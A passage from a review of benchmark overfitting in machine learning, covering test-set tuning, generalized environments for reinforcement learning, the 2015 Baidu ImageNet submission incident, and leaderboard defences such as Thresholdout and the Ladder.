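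They call it overtuning when the search replaces its current choice with one that looks better on validation data but is worse on new data. To measure it, they divide the performance lost on new data by the largest improvement the search had made over its starting point. Suppose the first configuration has a 20% error rate on new data, and the search finds one with 15% but finally settles on one with 16%. It has lost one of the five points it had gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. If it settles on one with 21%, the relative overtuning is 1.2, and the user would have done better to keep the first configuration.

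About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was under a tenth of the improvement. In about 10% the search chose a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the ratio of loss to improvement is unstable when the improvement is so small. Results varied widely across the seven studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

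In the study that Schneider and colleagues analysed most closely, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation also reduced overtuning, compared with a single validation set. Overtuning involves the validation data, not the test data, so the user gets a worse model but the published test score can still be accurate.

### Tuning directly on the test set

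Langford's remedy for parameter tweak overfitting included rejecting papers that do it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that the practice is common, partly because the organisers of some benchmarks withhold the official test labels, so researchers use the public validation data both to choose settings and to report results. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, keeps the version of the model that scores best on the same pictures it uses for the final score.

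They measured the effect on five benchmarks, two of image-like data and three of language tasks, with eight model designs for each. They ran each design 30 times, each time with a new division of the data and 30 randomly chosen configurations, for a total of 36,000 trained models. In each run they picked one configuration by its validation score and one by its test score, and compared the two on the test set.

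Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by 0.99 to 1.58 points on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. This is less informative than it sounds, because the configuration with the best test score cannot score below another from the same run. The gain is therefore never negative, and enough runs will make almost any effect of this kind significant.

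On the two image benchmarks and MRPC, the gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of the 24 designs. One reason is that the validation and test sets often favoured the same configuration, including in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new pictures, the ones tuned on the test set had no clear advantage, so the original gain was mostly luck.

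The gain looks more harmless than it is when compared with the variation between runs. Averaging over several runs reduces random variation but not a consistent bias. For RoBERTa-base, a language model tested on MRPC, the gain was 1.18 points and the standard deviation between runs was 1.36. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the random error to about 0.25 points, but the gain of 1.18 points remains.

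Tuning every model on the test set instead of the validation set hardly changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, with scores too close to separate. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. Disclosure would be better than the current habit of calling the same data "validation" in one place and "test" in another.

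However, their design makes stable rankings likely. Every model got 30 configurations, chosen at random without using earlier scores, and the models compared on each benchmark were similar enough to gain about equally. Cawley and Talbot had found a case where the ranking changed because one method gained much more than another. The experiment also covers only a single search, and does not test what happens when many teams reuse a test set for years and publish what worked.

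In practice, competing teams also tune unequally, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data favours the first. In their MRPC results, when all models were tuned on validation data, DeBERTa-v3-small came first with 86.23% and RoBERTa-base second with 85.96%. If RoBERTa-base alone had been tuned on the test set, its reported score would have been 87.13%, enough for first place.

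## Whiteson and colleagues on reinforcement learning benchmarks, 2009 to 2011

Falkenauer and Langford mostly relied on researchers and reviewers to guard against overfitting. Shimon Whiteson, Brian Tanner, Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone wanted a test that would give sound results even if designers cared only about their scores. They worked on reinforcement learning, where they thought the danger of overfitting was especially serious.

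In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. It searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Most test environments are computer simulations. In Mountain Car, for example, a car with an engine too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the top.

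### Why simulators make overfitting easy

Many distributions could have produced the same few hundred examples, so a designer who has only those examples does best with an algorithm that works well on all the likely distributions. This limits overfitting to the benchmark but doesn't prevent it, as Langford's "old datasets" shows. A simulator removes even this partial protection, because the designer can generate unlimited data, try any number of learning rates and ways of describing the state, and learn more about the future test each time.

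In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) gave an extreme example of benchmark overfitting. Researchers already know the optimal policy for Mountain Car, so a "learning algorithm" could follow it from the first step without ever changing it. No other algorithm could score higher, and one that really learns would lose reward while it explored. The fake learner would fail on almost any other task, but running Mountain Car again with fresh data would not reveal this.

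They also thought an overfitted method does more harm in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. Adapting an ordinary classifier to a new problem may take only computer time. A reinforcement learning agent often has to earn reward while it learns, and if its settings suit only one environment, someone must try bad settings in each new one, perhaps on a physical machine.

### Fitting and overfitting

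In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described testing as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who runs it in a series of independent trials that each produce a score. They called benchmark overfitting in general "evaluation overfitting".

Whiteson and colleagues assumed that the designer is self-interested and will submit whichever agent scores best, even if it is useless elsewhere. They meant this as a worst case, not a description of how researchers behave, and thought that most bias was unintentional. If even a designer who wants to exploit the test can do no better than build a good agent, well-meaning designers need not worry about their own biases.

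Whiteson and colleagues use "data overfitting" for the ordinary kind, in which a trained model, such as a policy, overfits one sample of data from an environment. In "environment overfitting", the learning algorithm itself suits the test environment but does badly in other environments for which the designer intended it. This is essentially Falkenauer's "method overfitting", the term the 2009 paper still used. They considered data overfitting a minor concern in reinforcement learning, since a simulator supplies unlimited fresh data, and concentrated on environment overfitting.

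Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which is customising an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, from overfitting, which is customising it to the test at the expense of the target. Judging whether a specialised method is overfitted therefore requires knowing what it is for. For example, a rule that packs only exact triples is well fitted to a factory whose items always come in exact triples, but overfitted if the factory's orders vary.

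In reinforcement learning the target usually contains more than one environment. If there were only one and the designer knew it exactly, a computer could work out the best policy in advance and the agent would have nothing to learn. This is true even if the environment is random, because learning helps only with uncertainty that data can reduce. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair will predict the next roll no better after watching a thousand rolls, though the rolls would help someone who didn't know whether it was loaded.

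### Three ways to test on many environments

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is to test the agent in many environments that the designer cannot predict individually. They define a generalized environment as a pair G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over Θ. For each trial, the evaluator draws one environment θ from Θ according to μ.

In one such task, from a 2008 competition, an agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering near a fixed point in an unknown wind. Each θ was a pair of wind speeds, one along each of two axes. Θ contained every pair of speeds between −5 and 5 metres per second, and all pairs were equally likely under μ.

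Suppose, to simplify, that the air is still in 20% of trials and windy in the rest. A controller designed for still air scores 100 there and 20 in wind. Another controller spends some time measuring the wind and scores 80 in both conditions. If the evaluator tests only in still air, the specialised controller wins 100 to 80. Across all trials, the specialised controller averages 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, and the other averages 80.

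In the *open generalized methodology*, the designer knows G and can practise on any number of environments drawn from it. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. The designer knows the range of possible winds but not the wind in the next trial, so tailoring the agent to one wind lowers its expected score. This protects against both data overfitting and environment overfitting. Since nothing about G is secret, researchers can also compare agents tested years apart.

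The weakness of the open methodology is that G may be only a rough model of the target distribution. A designer who knows that the test winds never exceed 5 metres per second can submit an agent that crashes at 6, and the test will not reveal this. Whiteson and colleagues call it *uncertainty overfitting* when an agent does well on G but poorly on the true target distribution. In 2009 they accepted this limit because researchers who keep working on a benchmark come to know its distribution anyway. In 2011 they proposed two ways around it.

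The *secret generalized methodology* hides G from the designer. The designer receives a fixed set of practice environments, and the evaluator tests the agent on a different sample. Several distributions could have produced the practice set, so the designer needs an agent that would do well under any plausible one. The evaluator does not have to write down Θ and μ, as long as they can obtain sample environments. Similarly, people collect labelled photographs without first defining the distribution of all photographs.

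Researchers normally test their own algorithms, but under this methodology that would reveal the secret. A neutral third party whom all the designers trust is therefore needed, and it must protect the secret for as long as people want to compare new agents with old ones. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for a competition where everyone enters at about the same time, but probably not for tracking a field's progress over years.

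Hiding G works less well when the designer has many practice environments. Ten versions of the helicopter task contain 20 wind speeds, and the largest of 20 random values between −5 and 5 metres per second is about 4.5 on average. A contestant who could measure the winds could therefore estimate the limit closely. Secrecy also does not make G more realistic. If real winds reach 10 metres per second, a secret test that stops at 5 provides no direct evidence about how the agent would handle stronger winds.

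The *meta-generalized methodology* uses a second level of random sampling instead of secrecy. The evaluator defines H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩, where Γ is a set of generalized environments and τ is a distribution over them. For example, each generalized environment might be the weather in one region. The evaluator draws a region at random, runs the agent on a series of days there, then repeats this with another region. H can be public because the designer does not know which regions will be drawn.

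Days in the same series share a region, unlike days drawn from one large mixture of weather, so after a few calm days the agent can reasonably expect another. A good agent therefore learns about the region as well as about each day's wind.

The meta-generalized methodology can require a prohibitive number of trials, such as 10,000 for 100 regions with 100 days in each. Someone also has to specify H, and a designer can fit an agent to H just as to G, so the problem remains. A mistake in H may do less harm than one in G, though, because H already allows for some uncertainty about the target.

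### Combining scores from different environments

Scores from many environments are hard to combine by averaging because the size of a reward is often arbitrary. Mountain Car's designers could have chosen a reward of −1,000 per step instead of −1 without changing the best policy.

Suppose agent X scores −120 on Mountain Car and −30 on another task, while agent Y scores −100 and −60. X has the better average, −75 against −80. If the evaluator multiplies all Mountain Car rewards by ten, the averages become −615 for X and −530 for Y. Y now has the better average, although neither agent has behaved differently.

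Whiteson and colleagues suggested the sign test as an alternative. The evaluator runs two agents, X and Y, in the same environments and counts how often X outscores Y. If the agents were equally good and there were no ties, X would win 59 or more of 100 trials only about 4% of the time, so 59 wins would be fairly good evidence that X wins more often than not. The units of reward do not matter because the test compares scores only within each environment.

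But the sign test ignores the size of each win or loss. In the helicopter event of a 2009 competition, one entry performed best in 19 of 20 test runs, crashed in the other, and finished second overall. A sign test against any one of its rivals would have favoured it, even though the crash would probably matter to anyone using a real helicopter. Whiteson and colleagues recommended using averages when the environments are similar and represent a real uncertainty, such as the wind, and the sign test when the tasks are very different.

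### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated the open methodology with an ability that would be useless in a single known environment. Tile coding divides the range of each measurement, such as a car's position, into intervals, and the agent learns separate values for each. The designer has to know the range in advance. If eight intervals cover positions from 0 to 800 but the car only moves between 0 and 8, every position falls into the first interval and the agent cannot tell them apart.

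Whiteson and colleagues compared three families of agents. The adaptive agents were not given the range of values in advance. They expanded their grid whenever a value fell outside it and kept what they had learned. The fixed-range agents used a grid wide enough for every environment in the experiment. The informed agents, called "cheaters" in the paper, were given the exact range for each environment.

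The test used generalized versions of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World, three standard problems. In each version, the environments differed in how much random noise affected the agent's actions and in whether the starting state was fixed or random. They also differed in how the simulator transformed the measurements, for instance by scaling, shifting or inverting them, so the range of values varied widely from one environment to another.

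Each family had 3,024 configurations, which combined seven learning rates, nine values of the parameter λ, four choices for the number of grids, four grid resolutions and three grid layouts. Whiteson and colleagues ran every configuration once in each of 25 tuning environments, for a total of 75,600 trials per family for each generalized problem. They then tested the best configuration in 100 new environments, where any luck in its tuning score would not carry over.

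The adaptive agents did significantly better than the fixed-range agents on all three problems and roughly matched the informed ones. The sign test also favoured the adaptive agents over the fixed-range ones, and found no significant difference between the adaptive and informed agents. This suggests that having to learn the range reduced performance only slightly over trials of 70,000 steps, though it does not prove that the adaptive and informed agents are equally good.

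When Whiteson and colleagues combined the three problems into one, the choice of measure began to matter. In head-to-head trials, the adaptive configuration with the highest average did significantly worse than one they had chosen for winning such comparisons. This shows that the two measures can favour different agents, but not that averaging is wrong, because the test used the same criterion that had selected the winner.

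They acknowledged that the setup was artificial and that they had designed it to favour the adaptive agents, by choosing variations that would make a fixed range a handicap. The experiment therefore shows that a generalized test can detect a useful kind of adaptation, but provides little evidence about how much tile coding needs it in practice. They also argued, but did not test, that the adaptive agents would have had no advantage in a single environment, because a designer could look up the range.

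### The competitions of 2008 and 2009

Whiteson and colleagues originally developed generalized environments for a public contest, which Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) describe in their *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*. The contest ran from November 2007 to July 2008, had six problems, and used new forms of evaluation to encourage robust learning.

The helicopter event followed the secret methodology. Contestants received ten practice versions of the task, and the organisers tested each entry on 15 others, for 1,000 flights each. The winning team had evolved a separate neural network for each practice wind. Even the better type of network did about ten times worse on average across all ten winds than in the wind it had evolved for.

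The team won by trying all ten networks during the test. In each new wind, the agent flew once with each and then used the best one for the remaining 990 flights. Every other team incurred at least 100 times the penalty. The entry did adapt to the wind, as the organisers wanted, but only by choosing from ten policies. This was enough because the wind stayed constant and only two numbers varied.

In 2009 the organisers made the wind rise and fall during a flight. The same team tried its 2008 strategy on the new practice versions, using networks evolved for them, and about 10% of the runs ended in crashes. The 2008 strategy was simply well fitted if the target was steady wind, but if the target was wind in general, it was arguably a case of uncertainty overfitting, even though the organisers had kept the distribution secret.

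In the Tetris event, the organisers also used ten environments for the public leaderboard and ten others for the final test, so contestants could not use leaderboard scores to fit the final environments one by one. Tanner (2008) announced in *First Dump of the Secret Code*, a message to contestants, that he had published the hidden environments and the programs that generated them. Researchers could then study the results in detail, but those environments could no longer serve as a secret test.

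### Overfitting in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent is a large neural network, often trained and tested agents on the same Atari video games. A program called Brute made the danger of this obvious. It searched for good sequences of actions and replayed them without looking at the screen, and in 2015 it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

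Researchers responded by adding randomness to the test. For example, they started games from varied positions or used "sticky actions", which make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one. These changes defeat Brute, because a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) checked whether the changes also expose overfitted neural networks.

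They trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in randomly generated mazes, then tested them on a separate set of mazes. They compared convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the maze, with fully connected networks, which have to learn about each position separately. The table gives average scores, out of a maximum of 2.1, for the best three agents of each type on the simplest mazes.

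| Training mazes | Training score, both types | Test score, convolutional | Test score, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All eight groups of agents have the same perfect training score, so a benchmark that used only the training mazes would rank them equal. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues flipped the value of each object in the training mazes at random, so that nothing an agent learned there would help elsewhere. With 100 training mazes, the convolutional agents scored −0.6 in the test but still scored 2.1 in training, which they could only have done by memorising the mazes.

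Sticky actions and random starts did not reliably expose this memorisation. Agents trained on only ten mazes failed in new mazes, but they kept high scores in the original ten when Zhang and colleagues added either kind of randomness. The networks could recover from small disturbances in a maze they had memorised. Such a test is weak, as the die example shows, because a random disturbance in a known maze does not make the agent uncertain about which maze it faces. Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test environments even when they are noisy.

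Zhang and colleagues' results also limit the 2011 claim that data overfitting is a minor concern in reinforcement learning. That claim concerned agents that keep learning during the test and a designer who can always generate fresh data. Their agents learned from a limited set of mazes and could not learn from the test mazes, so they overfitted much as a classifier does when trained on too few examples.

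The number of training environments an agent needs depends on the task. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents moved through mazes up to 25 squares wide but saw only the 9-by-9 patch around them, so they had to remember where they had been. Even after training on 20,000 mazes, they did considerably worse in new ones.

Varied simulations may also make agents seem to generalise better than they do. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents generalised well in simulated tasks once the training data were diverse enough, but overfitted more when they observed natural images. A likely reason is that simulations contain less noise and fewer misleading patterns. An agent can therefore pass a test on unseen simulated environments and still do poorly in the real world.

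### When nobody can define the distribution

Whiteson and colleagues' approach works best when someone can describe how environments vary, as with the wind. It is much harder to apply to a claim that one algorithm is generally better than another. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare such claims to generalising from a few samples of a biased distribution. The Atari games, for example, are not a random sample of all the environments where people might use an algorithm.

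Whiteson and colleagues recommend experiments that explain why an algorithm fails, much as Hooker had done for heuristics. For example, Baird's counterexample, an environment with seven states, shows how a standard learning method can break down under certain conditions. An engineer can then check whether a practical problem has those conditions. This approach requires expert judgement about which conditions matter, but no distribution over environments.

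Patterson and colleagues also discuss a bias that remains even when the test environments are unseen. Designers understand their own algorithm better than the competing algorithms and spend more time tuning it. Whiteson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving every family the same 3,024 configurations. When equal treatment would take too many resources, Patterson and colleagues suggest handicapping the new algorithm, for instance with a smaller network. If it still performs better, its advantage would probably be larger under fair conditions.

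They still consider Mountain Car useful because a poor score on such a well-understood problem can reveal a weakness in an algorithm, even though an agent that learns nothing can get a perfect score. For example, an older algorithm with tile coding finds a good policy there in about a dozen episodes, while DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, learns much more slowly and settles on a worse one.

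## The reusable holdout and the Ladder: limiting what a hidden test set reveals

In the ImageNet competition, teams labelled the test pictures with their own programs and sent the labels to a server, which compared them with the hidden answers and returned a score. The rules allowed two submissions a week. On 11 May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to AIwire (2015).

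Eight days later, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had used several accounts to get round the limit. On 2 June, it identified the group as a team from Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They asked Baidu's team not to submit anything for 12 months, because a new system that built on these results would keep the advantage. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu later dismissed the team's lead scientist.

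The organisers explained that the extra submissions could help in two ways. The team could pick the luckiest of many similar systems, and it could use the test scores to decide what to work on next. The first effect was probably small. The test set had 100,000 pictures, so a measured error rate near 4.6% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. If 200 unrelated and equally good systems were tested, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. But similar systems make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best of them gains less. The gain from using test scores to guide later work isn't limited in this way and could be larger.

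### Recovering answers from scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, presented the voting trick described earlier as an attack that climbs a leaderboard without looking at the data. The attack takes a majority vote over the random sets of answers that score at least 50%. A slightly stronger version also uses the sets that score below 50% by reversing every answer, so a set of yes/no answers that is 49.6% correct becomes 50.4% correct.

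Suppose the hidden test has n = 10,000 yes/no questions and the attacker submits k = 400 random sets of answers. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so on average they fall √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from the mean of 50%. After the attacker flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, the 400 sets average about 50.4% correct.

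On each question, the 400 votes include on average 3.2 more right answers than wrong ones. The difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of √400, or 20. The majority is right when the difference is positive, which happens about 56% of the time. On new questions, it is right only 50% of the time.

As long as k is much smaller than n, the score of the vote on the hidden set is approximately

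1/2 + (1/π) · √(k/n).

Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the excess over 50%, so 1,600 submissions would raise the score to between 62% and 63%. Picking the best of 400 random sets is far less effective, giving a score of only about 51.5%. The vote is the only submission that depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to invalidate the guarantee for models fixed in advance.

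Rounding the scores slightly does not stop the attack. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded them to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works even if the scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For 10,000 questions, that is one percentage point.

Blum and Hardt also simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The vote scored well on the leaderboard but only about 50% on the other 8,000 labels. A contest can therefore protect its prizes from this attack by deciding them on labels the leaderboard never used, but the leaderboard is still wrong while the contest runs.

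### Thresholdout

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to draw valid conclusions when researchers choose each analysis based on earlier results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues proposed a practical algorithm called Thresholdout. The designer can use the training set freely but learns about the holdout only through the algorithm's answers.

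A designer can ask for the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for each example, such as whether a model is right. Thresholdout then does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
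4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that a designer cannot learn exactly where a difference falls relative to it. If a model is right on 90% of the training examples and 88% of the holdout, the designer will probably get back 90%. If the figures are 99% and 85%, the designer gets a number near 85% and loses one unit of budget.

The proof relies on differential privacy, a property developed to protect personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example in its data hardly changes the probabilities of its possible answers. However the designer uses these answers, the result also depends very little on any one holdout example, so it cannot closely fit the holdout's peculiarities.

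Suppose the designer asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the true value with probability 1 − β. Thresholdout guarantees this, until its budget B runs out, if the number of holdout examples is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The required holdout size grows mainly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a designer can ask very many as long as few of them reveal a large gap between training and holdout results. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule, that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size, so a holdout twice as large can be used about four times as often.

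The constants hidden in this formula are very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, 95% confidence and a margin of 5 points, the conditions in the proof require about 69 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the values in the proof for direct use, and chose less cautious ones for their demonstration.

The demonstration used 20,000 artificial examples, half for training and half as the holdout. Each had 10,000 attributes and a yes/no label, all random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was not too weak in either, then combined the 500 strongest in a vote.

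With an ordinary holdout, this classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. It scored about the same on the training set, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the problem. The analyst had used the holdout twice, first to check the attributes and then to score the classifier built from them. This procedure looks much more like ordinary research than submitting random answers does.

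When the analyst used Thresholdout with a 4-point threshold, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was at most about 4 points off. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were in fact weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout can therefore be useful well outside the conditions of its proof, at least for this one procedure, but the experiments don't show how well it would work with those settings against someone trying to defeat it.

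Thresholdout uses up its budget fastest when training scores are poor estimates of performance on new data. A large neural network may be right on all its training examples but only 90% of new ones, so almost every question about it would use a unit of budget. The designer can avoid this by replacing the training score with another estimate, such as the score on a separate validation set, because the guarantee does not depend on where the estimate comes from.

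### The Ladder

Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² models on n examples if the designer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt avoided this obstacle by not requiring an accurate score for every submission, since a leaderboard usually shows only each team's best result.

Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a record of the best error rate so far and has a fixed step size η. If a new submission beats the record by more than η, the Ladder rounds the submission's error rate to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it shows the old record. For example, suppose the step is one percentage point and the record is 20%. If a submission has an error rate of 19.4%, the Ladder shows 20%. If the error rate is 18.7%, it shows 19%, and the next submission to set a record must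 have an error rate below 18%.

This defeats the majority vote because most random submissions get the same answer, so the attacker cannot tell the slightly good ones from the slightly bad ones. It also limits any other attack. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so with a step of one percentage point the record can change only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Anyone who knows when the record changed and to what value can reconstruct everything the Ladder has returned.

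The union bound therefore has far fewer possible models to cover. Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and a suitable step, the published record is, with high probability, within an amount of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the lowest true error rate among the models submitted so far. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, their full formula gives a margin of about 16 points with 95% confidence. The corresponding figure for ordinary exact scores was 68 points. A million submissions raise the Ladder's margin only to about 19 points.

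These are worst-case guarantees, and a margin of 16 points is still too wide for comparing good classifiers. The step that gives this margin is also about 5 points, so the leaderboard would hide most of the improvements that researchers care about. The theory is more helpful for showing how the amount of test data needed grows with k. To keep the error from the majority vote constant, the test set must grow in proportion to k if the leaderboard reports exact scores, √k if it adds noise to every score, and log k if it uses the Ladder.

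Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), even for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) came closer to this limit with a randomised version of the Ladder, whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4. Ignoring logarithms, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many examples with the original Ladder, about 5.7 times as many with the randomised one, and four times as many at the theoretical limit.

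Blum and Hardt designed a version of the Ladder for real competitions that doesn't require anyone to choose a step. It compares the new submission with the previous best one, example by example, and requires an improvement of at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of 10,000 examples, the new one has to be better by about 0.22 points. This threshold is much more practical than 5 points, but the rule is a heuristic without the same proof. Under the majority-vote attack, the error in its published score was about what chance would produce in the best of k random submissions.

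They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder changed the order of only three entries in the public top ten and two in the private top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little damage to a leaderboard that is already reliable, but not that this contest needed it.

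*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 test items and 8,000 queries. An attack using only the returned scores succeeded in all 20 runs against plain reuse and in none against the Ladder. Plain reuse was also safe from that attack once the test had at least 3,200 items. Organisers who can afford a larger test set can therefore get the same protection from this attack without the Ladder.

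The Ladder assumes that each competitor has only one account, but Baidu's team had more than one. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a competitor with 30 accounts would require a test set about 30 times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. Any submission, whoever sent it, then has to beat the existing entry at some rank before it changes anything.

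Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes that the hidden examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so neither can correct an unrepresentative benchmark.

### Why few leaderboards adopted them

Competition organisers mostly rely on simpler protections. Kaggle divides its test set into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains. In some competitions it also withholds the test questions and runs each submission on them itself. DrivenData's *Is there a public and private leaderboard?* says all its competitions have a private leaderboard, which decides the winners. When a contestant asked for more than three submissions a week, a reply on the DrivenData forum explained that the limit was meant to prevent overfitting.

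*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends the same division, with the final evaluation using only examples for which the server has never returned a score. This division is probably the main reason competitions have had little use for the Ladder. A private test set protects the prizes without noise, a step size or any assumption about accounts, and contestants still get ordinary scores while they work.

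However, the private set works because the contest ends. Once the organisers of a permanent benchmark publish its private scores, later designers can respond to them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that adaptive reuse of benchmarks goes on for years, which is when Thresholdout and the Ladder would be most useful.

Permanent benchmarks do not use them either, probably for several reasons. Someone has to keep the answers secret and run the server indefinitely, whereas many benchmarks publish their answers so that anyone can run the test. Researchers also want to know exactly how each version of a system did, and the Ladder would hide small but real gains. This loss may matter less than it seems, since Bertran and colleagues found that AI research agents did about as well when told only whether each model beat the previous best.

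The strongest reason is that the harm seems small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new system scores well above the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

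### Benchmarks with several scores

That explanation assumes there is a single best system. Benchmarks for language models often combine several tasks, and users may care about cost or safety as well as accuracy. A company that needs translation and one that needs mathematics can reasonably choose different models from the same results. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) showed that these differing priorities make a hidden test set much harder to protect.

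Their example has three models and two tasks. The table gives each model's error rates and its overall error rate under two weightings of the tasks.

| Model, in order of submission | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 10 points and the third sets no record. A Ladder that used only this average would reveal nothing new about the third model. But a user who cares only about task 2 should choose the third model, which beats the second by 30 points on that task. A leaderboard that serves both kinds of user has to report both the second and third models as improvements.

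Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by at least a given margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 10 percentage points, the capacity is 11, because the error rate can fall from 100% to 0% in ten steps. If users may weight the criteria in any proportion, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

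This matters because the leaderboard must give an accurate score to every new best model. An attacker who can make each submission the best under some weighting gets an accurate score for each one, so the Ladder no longer provides protection. Keeping those scores accurate is then as hard as answering any other series of adaptively chosen questions.

For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test set size needed in the worst case grows as log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of log k, the required size grows as √k. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million increases log k by half but makes √k ten times as large. The √k growth occurs even if the leaderboard shows only which model is approximately the best, and even if users fix all the weightings in advance.

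Less data would be needed if users could rank models on only one criterion at a time, without combining criteria. The amount needed would then reach √k only if the number of criteria were on the order of k, and no ordinary benchmark has close to that many. But some users would be unable to compare models on the mixture of tasks they need.

Allouah and Duchi also extended the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a new model's scores, with some noise, only if they improve on the earlier results by a margin under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria. It has to check every permitted weighting because a model that scores poorly under the current one may be the best under a later one. Its guarantee is close to the theoretical limit when the frontier capacity is small. When the capacity is large, adding noise to every answer is the better method, and the test set has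 to grow as √k.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

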